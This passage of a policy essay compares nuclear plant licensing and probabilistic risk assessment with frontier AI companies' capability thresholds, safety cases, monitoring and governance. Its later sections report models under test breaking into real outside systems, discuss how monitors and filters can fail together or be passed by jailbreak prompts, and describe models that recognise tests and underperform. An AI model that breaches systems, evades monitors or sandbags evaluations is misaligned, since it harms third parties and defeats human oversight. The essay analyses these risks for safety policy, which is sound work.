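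The ACRS believes that peer review, which US plants have used for decades, can reduce concerns about the quality of the calculations. It was less satisfied with the guidance on defense in depth and safety margins, under which owners are to justify that they have maintained both but get little help in deciding whether they have. NRC staff currently check these judgments when they review comparable changes. The committee recommended that the staff audit the first changes that owners approve themselves.

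### Accidents observed and accidents predicted

After Fukushima, several researchers counted past accidents and compared the result with the industry's estimates. Raju found that commercial reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012 and that eight had suffered significant melting of fuel. They were two French reactors at Saint-Laurent (in 1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island Unit 2, Chernobyl Unit 4, Greifswald Unit 5 in East Germany (1989), and three at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues collected other estimates, including two by Cochran and one by Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence:

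| Study | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | One accident per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran, 2011 | 11, including experimental and prototype reactors | 14,400 | 1,300 reactor-years |
| Cochran, 2012 | 6 | 15,400 | 2,600 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues, 2012 | 4, the most severe only | 14,500 | 3,600 |
| Raju, counting each Fukushima reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju, counting Fukushima once | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |

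Reactor companies had published far lower figures for their new designs. Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR, and Westinghouse one in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's state nuclear company gave one in 10 million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam.

Raju tested whether chance could explain the difference. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of exactly n accidents in T reactor-years is

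P(n) = (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

At Areva's rate, 15,247 reactor-years would produce 0.011 accidents on average, and the chance of six or more would be about 2 in a million billion. Raju concluded that the record rules out the industry's figures with very high confidence, even if safety has improved exponentially over time or differs considerably between regions.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is less conclusive than it appears. None of the accidents happened in an EPR or an AP1000. The two Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no close Western equivalent. Siu and colleagues object that dividing accidents by reactor-years ignores differences in design, site and operation, as well as the improvements many owners have made to their plants since the accidents. Among US boiling water reactors alone, recent PRA estimates range from 4 to 80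 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

A fairer test compares older plants with estimates made for older plants. If every reactor in the world had matched the highest of those US estimates, the 15,247 reactor-years would have produced 1.2 accidents on average, and the chance of six or more would have been about 1 in 600. At the upper bound that Rasmussen's team gave in WASH-1400 in 1975, one accident in 3,300 reactor-years, the chance of six or more would have been about one in three. The world's record is therefore hard to reconcile with the lower estimates but consistent with that upper bound.

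The right count of accidents also depends on its purpose. Each Fukushima reactor contributed its own years of operation, so Raju reasonably counts three accidents there when calculating an average rate. But the formula for P(n) assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami caused all three, so six is the better count for a test of probability. Raju also includes Three Mile Island among five accidents with large releases, although its containment held. Excluding it leaves four, or one per 3,800 reactor-years.

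Restricting the comparison to similar plants leaves too few accidents to estimate their frequency precisely. US commercial reactors had one core-damage accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years up to the mid-2010s. With a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 700 to one in 160,000 reactor-years, which includes nearly everyone's estimate.

Defenders of PRA have also pooled data from dissimilar reactors. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (*Nuclear Technology*, 1981) concluded that WASH-1400's core-melt probability could not be an underestimate. One of its three data sets combined US Navy reactors with commercial ones, although the Navy builds and operates its reactors very differently.

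Raju also suggests that companies would not fight so hard to limit their liability for accidents if they believed their own risk figures. This evidence is weak, because a company may sensibly avoid even a tiny chance of a ruinous loss.

Siu and colleagues rightly call worldwide averages too coarse for decisions about a particular plant. They also acknowledge that a large gap between those averages and PRA results should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. The record gives regulators more reason to trust a PRA's ranking of a plant's weaknesses than its estimate of total risk, but a rule with a numerical limit depends on that estimate.

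### Executive Order 14300 and the July 2026 proposal

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on May 23, 2025, directing the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The order called for clearer thresholds for safety assessments, strict limits on when the agency may demand design changes during construction, and longer license renewals where the data support them. The NRC describes its July 2026 proposal as the product of decades of experience, but acknowledges that some of the changes had not been priorities before the order.

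Two new sections, 50.220 and 52.220, would let applicants and owners propose risk-informed or performance-based criteria in place of prescriptive ones. Applicants and owners would have to state the conditions covered and the values or targets to be met, consider the combined effect of all their alternatives, and maintain defense in depth and safety margins. They could also depart from the general design criteria by justifying the departure in the application instead of seeking an exemption. The ACRS supported this approach, provided that each alternative has a sound technical basis.

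The plan resembles the voluntary version that the staff rejected in 2015, but that version would also have required owners to address significant risks that their PRAs revealed. The NRC's list of major provisions for 2026 includes no such requirement. Owners will propose alternatives where the old rule costs them money. Their proposals can remove waste, but they do less to find neglected dangers, which was half the purpose of the 2012 plan.

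The change to the control rod accidents shows both the appeal and the risk of flexibility. General Design Criterion 28 requires applicants to consider the ejection or dropping of a control rod. High pressure can eject a rod from a water-cooled reactor if its housing breaks, but a reactor cooled by molten salt at low pressure may have nothing that could drive a rod out with comparable force. However, letting applicants choose a substitute accident resembles the practice of the 1950s, when they proposed their own maximum credible accidents with inconsistent results. Applicants now have much better tools, but they still have an interest in choosing an accident that their design handles well, so the reviewer must be able to propose a worse one.

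In the agency's announcement (NRC, 2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh said that the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed the safe deployment of reactors. The agency estimates that it would save the NRC and industry $1.86 billion before discounting, or $802 million if future savings are discounted at 7% a year. A small increase in risk could cancel even the larger figure. If a severe accident cost $200 billion, an amount assumed here for illustration, raising the chance of one such accident over the same period by about one percentage point would offset the undiscounted savings.

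### Supporters, critics and reviewers

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes nuclear power, supports much of the program but not all of the NRC's conduct. In the group's September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, its president, Judi Greenwald, said that many of the rules would make licensing more effective and efficient, but that the NRC "must put guardrails in place". The group wants the agency to publish the commissioners' voting records and what the staff sends them, and to check that the rules work together. It argues that durable rules both give developers certainty and reassure the public.

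The Union of Concerned Scientists is much more critical, but its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) addresses the security rule that the NRC proposed in June, not the July licensing proposal. Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, said that the rule's clear objective was "simply to save reactor owners money". According to the group, guards would no longer have to prevent attacks that could cause severe damage and a larger radioactive release than the Three Mile Island accident did, and owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. The group welcomed stricter protection for certain fuels that terrorists might use to make weapons.

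Lyman's first objection is to the result the rule would require, which is a separate matter from whether owners should be free to choose the means. A performance-based rule can be strict or lenient, depending on the result it requires. The security proposal would change both the result and the means, by permitting a worse outcome and allowing owners to use fewer guards.

In September 2026 the NRC also made a proposal on new requirements for existing plants, which the backfit rule governs. This affects the July proposal because flexible licensing relies partly on correcting errors later. If an applicant's estimate proves too optimistic once the plant is running, the NRC may need to require a change. The harder it is to require changes, the more confidence the NRC needs in the original estimate.

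Flexible criteria also increase the need for independent review, because someone has to judge whether each alternative leaves enough margin. In its review of the July proposal, the ACRS warned that the drive to eliminate prescriptive requirements could introduce new vulnerabilities. The committee had already concentrated that review on five topics it considered novel or noteworthy. The rule the NRC announced in November narrows the committee's future reviews to safety-significant issues, so the agency's own staff will make more of these judgments.

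## What the nuclear experience implies for AI capability thresholds

Companies that build the most capable AI models face a problem much like the AEC's around 1960. They have little experience of serious accidents, no accepted way to calculate overall risk, and products that change faster than researchers can study them. Many have responded as the AEC did, by deciding in advance what to guard against. They name a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, set a level (a "capability threshold") at which each becomes a serious danger, and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organization METR, lists twelve developers with such policies.

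*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for guidance on AI, most of them about weapons, treaties and international agencies. A newer group draws on the safety regulation of power plants. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, spreads as software and develops much faster than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. AI developers do not derive their capability thresholds from reactor licensing, so the comparison between a threshold and a design-basis value is an inference from the two histories.

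### Google's five critical levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the fourth edition of the company's policy, version 3.1, which appeared in April. It was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google's staff start from the "foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm. They then define a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm in that way. There are five:

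| Domain | A model reaches the critical level when it | Recommended security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior where the stakes are high | 2+ |
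| AI research: acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can fully automate any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research institute. Each higher level requires a company to keep out more skilled thieves. Theft matters because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can remove its safeguards.

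Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google tests how close the model is to each critical level. It also sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each level, because a model might otherwise pass the level before the next round of tests. If a model reaches a critical level, Google may release it to the public only after judging the remaining risk acceptable. That judgment must include a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

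Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as an acceptable risk, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. This reasoning resembles the bounding argument in reactor licensing and has the same weakness, since it works only if the company has identified the right paths to harm and put the thresholds in the right places.

Google has revised its list repeatedly. Version 1.0, in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, in the AGORA database of AI policies). In February 2025 Google added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others (AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). It added harmful manipulation that September (*DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*).

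In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked" levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and use details about where it is running. This was the fourth edition of its framework in 23 months, whereas the NRC's list of design-basis accidents had gone more than 30 years without a revision based on operating experience. Frequent revision is a strength, but a company that faithfully followed the 2024 list would have had no threshold for manipulation.

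### Different lists, and a duty to look further

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. That version dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks, five months before Google added harmful manipulation to its own list. The two companies had access to much the same research, so their lists reflect judgment as well as evidence, as the choice of design-basis accidents did.

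In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already rewriting its framework by then.

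Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels on the rules for biology laboratories, which are stricter for more dangerous germs. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes the four or more levels in Anthropic's first policy, which range from small models that pose little danger to speculative future ones. In the third version of the policy, released in February 2026, Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry.

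Google warns that its security recommendations will do little good unless all leading developers follow them. A careful AI company cannot stop criminals from using a careless competitor's model. Reactor owners cannot say the same about containments, because a strong one protects the people who live around it even if every other plant has a weak one.

The European Union has gone furthest toward a common list. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the relevant high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025.

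Under the code, every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, based on what they know about the model, similar models, serious incidents and near misses. They must then analyze any that prove systemic in the same way as the four named risks.

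The code therefore combines a fixed list with something like the "blank sheet of paper" in the NRC's 2026 guide to Part 53. The fixed list is easier to enforce, because a regulator can see at once that a company has skipped cyberattacks but would have to do much of the search itself to show that the company had missed a fifth risk. Google's own framework has a looser version of the duty to search, under which the company continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains and updates its approach "as appropriate".

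### Matching the terms

The main nuclear concepts have counterparts in Google's framework:

| Nuclear regulation | AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| A listed hazard, such as flooding | A risk domain, such as cyberattacks |
| A design-basis value, such as a flood height | A critical capability level |
| Safety-related equipment | The safeguards required at that level |
| An accident missing from the list | A dangerous ability that belongs to no domain |
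| A tsunami height set too low | A capability threshold set too high |

A plant owner or AI company can comply fully with the rules and still leave the public unprotected if a design-basis flood height is set too low or a capability threshold is set too high. The flood height specifies how severe a flood the plant's defenses must withstand. The capability threshold specifies when a company must have defenses at all, so if it is too high, a dangerous model goes without them.

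The security levels are closer to the flood height in one respect, because they specify the strength of the attacker. Level 2+ is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google acknowledges that powerful states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only 2+ for such a model, partly because defenders could use AI too and partly because stricter security would slow innovation. Google has therefore chosen to leave theft by a determined state beyond the design basis. The NRC also excludes attacks by enemy states, but because it considers defending against them the government's job.

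Reactor designers size the pumps before construction begins. Google sets its thresholds in advance but may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate which will be suitable. This avoids committing to a useless safeguard, but the company may then be deciding how much protection is enough when the model is already finished and awaiting release.

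A model reaches the acceleration threshold only after it has sped up AI progress, which is like defining the design-basis flood as one that has already entered the generator room. Any earlier warning must come from the alert threshold. In October 2026 Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI was automating some parts of the research, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the company's safety report on one of its models.

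### Models that broke into real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk.

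OpenAI, Google and the EU code all listed cyberattacks as a hazard. But their thresholds were written mainly for a different sequence of events, in which a company releases a model and someone outside misuses it. Google defines its cyber level by how much a model helps with attacks, and requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. For the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes, Google also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research, but not for further development. A model undergoing a test has not been released, and may not count as in internal use either.

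OpenAI's 2025 framework covered models in development only from the Critical level upward, and no OpenAI model had received that rating when the breach occurred. The threshold was therefore too high for models still in the laboratory, just as TEPCO's assumed tsunami height was too low. The hazard listed in the framework occurred earlier in the model's life, and at a lower rating, than the safeguards were designed for.

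Reactor analysts made a similar mistake about timing when they concentrated on full-power operation and neglected shutdowns. The 1986 Chernobyl accident began during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Tests often require people to remove protections or create unusual conditions, so a safety analysis has to cover the tests as well as the product.

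A lesser event can show how a worse one could happen, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island. A breach at one company could therefore matter even if, on a fair reading of the documents, it falls well short of the severe harm that the thresholds concern.

Juraku and Sugawara found that Japanese nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Citing this research, Kierans and colleagues had warned in 2025 that AI companies could repeat the pattern if they used their most advanced models internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight. The breach supports their concern about the period before release, although it does not show that anyone at OpenAI overlooked a warning.

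OpenAI has since changed how it divides the problem. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the main protection is to contain models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments).

### Testing beyond the threshold

An AI developer could adapt the European stress tests by assuming that a model is more capable than its test results indicate and working out which safeguard would fail first. Google has only one critical level in each misuse domain, so a model that barely reaches the cyber level falls in the same class as one far above it. Reviewers have to distinguish between the two when they judge the remaining risk.

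A margin matters most where harm rises steeply. In a hypothetical example, an attack has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each with probability p. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p^10, which is about 3% when p is 70%, 11% when it is 80%, and 35% when it is 90%. In a test of single steps, the 90% model looks only moderately better than the 70% model, but it is about 12 times as likely to complete the attack. This is the AI equivalent of a cliff edge, and a user may be able to cross it by giving an existing model better tools or more computing time.

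In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) propose a buffer for such gains. In their illustrative safety case, the buffer covers a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts, and the effect of substantial further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new safety case. The EU code also tells companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

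Buhl and colleagues also want developers to justify their thresholds by arguing that models below them are safe enough. Google requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a critical level, not for the claim that every model below that level is acceptable.

The objection is that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and capability has no unit like the meter. Engineers can work out what another half meter of water would reach, but they cannot say in general what a model scoring five points higher on a test could do. A margin can also mislead, as it would have at Fukushima, if the estimate it is based on is wrong.

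This is a good argument against trusting a numerical margin, but a weaker one against assuming that safeguards fail, because that requires no forecast of capability. The nuclear stress tests assumed the loss of one power supply after another. An AI developer can similarly assume that users have found a prompt that defeats a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, then that the monitoring system has missed it, and record what protection is left.

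### Responses that do not depend on the cause

Like FLEX, some of OpenAI's new controls work without anyone identifying the cause of a problem. The company trains models in an environment without internet access and automatically halts the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These controls would apply whether a model had misunderstood its task, obeyed an intruder or found a badly configured server.

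Ee and colleagues recommend this kind of protection for risks nobody has seen before. They argue that access controls, monitoring and strong governance can help against unfamiliar threats, while defenses based on known methods of attack are less useful. They take the principle that layers should be independent and diverse from nuclear power, and cite Fukushima as an example of one cause defeating several layers at once.

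Independent safeguards may be hard to achieve in AI. A company might use one model to monitor another that it built from the same data by similar methods, and the two could share weaknesses, much as one flood can disable two backup diesel generators in the same basement. If a monitor and a separate filter each miss one attack in 100 and fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But if half the attacks that get past the monitor also get past the filter, one in 200 gets past both.

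A fast shutdown also helps only after someone has noticed the problem. A hypothetical agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) sends five requests a second to an outside system. It would send 432,000 requests if a day passed before anyone ordered a shutdown, then 175 more if the shutdown took 35 seconds. Most of the protection therefore comes from detection, which takes substantial computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs.

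The more basic objection is that a developer can shut down only the copies of a model it controls. FLEX crews know where the reactor is, but once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, no central switch will stop every copy. Responses that do not depend on the cause are most valuable during research and internal use, when the developer still controls the machines. After release, others must do much of the work, such as software companies repairing security flaws and laboratories screening orders for dangerous genetic material.

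### Reassessment when the evidence changes

Google has set itself a deadline for reassessment, which Japan's plant owners lacked before 2011. It reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. When it trains a model further, it also checks whether the new version needs a full assessment.

An AI model could pass both an alert threshold and the critical level above it between annual reviews. Suppose a company sets its alert threshold so that a model must triple its score on some measure to reach the critical level. That buffer lasts about nine and a half months if scores double every six months, and a little over six months if they double every four. Google's approach is to test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is fast enough to make the buffer too small.

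OpenAI handled Astra better than TEPCO handled its 15.7-meter tsunami estimate, after which TEPCO took no interim precautions. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on August 18, 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level, and confirmed the rating two weeks later. The comparison is somewhat generous to OpenAI, which had just experienced a breach, while TEPCO had only a calculation.

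A drawback of regular reassessment is that each review is also an opportunity to relax the rules. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges it still far from the critical level, the company may adjust the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was too sensitive, but an upcoming release would also give Google a reason to change it. Google may also count it in a model's favor that other companies offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the weakest safeguards could become the standard for all of them.

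The nuclear record suggests that an AI company should add inexpensive safeguards on early evidence, as Tokai's owner did with its wall, but should require stronger evidence and an outside review before it raises a threshold or removes a safeguard. The drawback is that some unnecessary safeguards will remain in place for a long time.

### Who sets the threshold, and who pays for it

Under Google's framework, an internal "governance function" decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, welcomes the tracked levels and stronger security but calls the governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. A company that sets a low threshold faces delays and pays for extra safeguards, while much of the harm from a high threshold would fall on other people.

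The people who assess the risks also work for the developer. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that about 90 specialists who evaluate Google's Gemini models were to move in September 2026 from DeepMind to the unit that handles public policy and government relations. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). These reports show that a developer can reorganize its own reviewers whenever it likes, which a reactor owner cannot do to the NRC, though neither report proves that the assessments became worse.

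Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. Several works on domestic safety in Hatz's review likewise call for a single outside body with the power to audit developers or respond to incidents.

The practical objection to regulators setting the thresholds is that companies know far more about their own models. An official setting thresholds from a distance might choose a test that is easy to administer but has little to do with the danger. Formal separation between regulators and companies is also not enough, as the Diet commission's findings about Japan's nuclear regulators showed.

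Some arrangements fall between self-regulation and a licensing agency. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside groups work on its premises to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the groups as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and lists rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can find weaknesses that OpenAI missed, but the company still sets the thresholds.

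In the Hamaoka fraud, Chubu Electric chose which simulations the regulator saw. An AI developer can similarly run a test many times with different prompts and tools and report only selected results. Outside reviewers should therefore see every run, or the developer should set the number of runs and the method of choosing among them before testing starts.

### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear engineers can calculate decay heat years before a plant exists, and from it the amount of cooling water the core will need. AI researchers have no settled theory that lets them derive from a model's size and training exactly which abilities it will have, or from a test score how much harm would follow. Ee and colleagues add that reactors come in fairly few, well-studied designs, change slowly and tend to fail in a standard order, while AI systems can fail in far more ways. They conclude that cybersecurity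 is a better example to follow.

Failure rates for AI are also missing. Koessler and colleagues would ideally define thresholds in terms of risk, as British nuclear regulators do when they treat a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. But they consider AI risk estimates too unreliable for this. They recommend that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds.

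It can be difficult to show by testing that an AI model stays within a numerical risk limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company will accept at most one additional catastrophic attack per 1,000 years, and that 50 groups each attempt one attack per year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 2 in 100,000. If testers observe no successes in n independent attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 2 in 100,000, they would need 150,000 attempts with no successes. No laboratory can run that many realistic trials with human volunteers, so evaluators test separate steps and use judgment to combine the results. A nuclear probabilistic risk assessment also combines the failure rates of parts, but many of those rates come from decades of operating records.

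Some AI models can also recognize that they are being tested, and may then behave better or perform worse than they would in ordinary use. Reactor safety has no real parallel, since measuring a flood does not change it. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on this possibility in its assessment of weapons risks. The simulations that Chubu left out at Hamaoka had been run and could be found, but if a model underperforms in every test, there may be no result that shows what it can do.

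Finally, most AI thresholds are not enforced by a licensing regulator. Developers have enforceable duties under the EU's AI Act, but they do not need a license to train a model. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but lets them choose the thresholds. The lack of licensing affects how unclear evidence is treated. At Tsuruga 2, uncertainty counted against the owner. Under Google's framework, a model is generally acceptable if the assessment does not show that it has reached a threshold, so uncertainty can favor release. Google reverses this for the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, it could significantly undermine human control.
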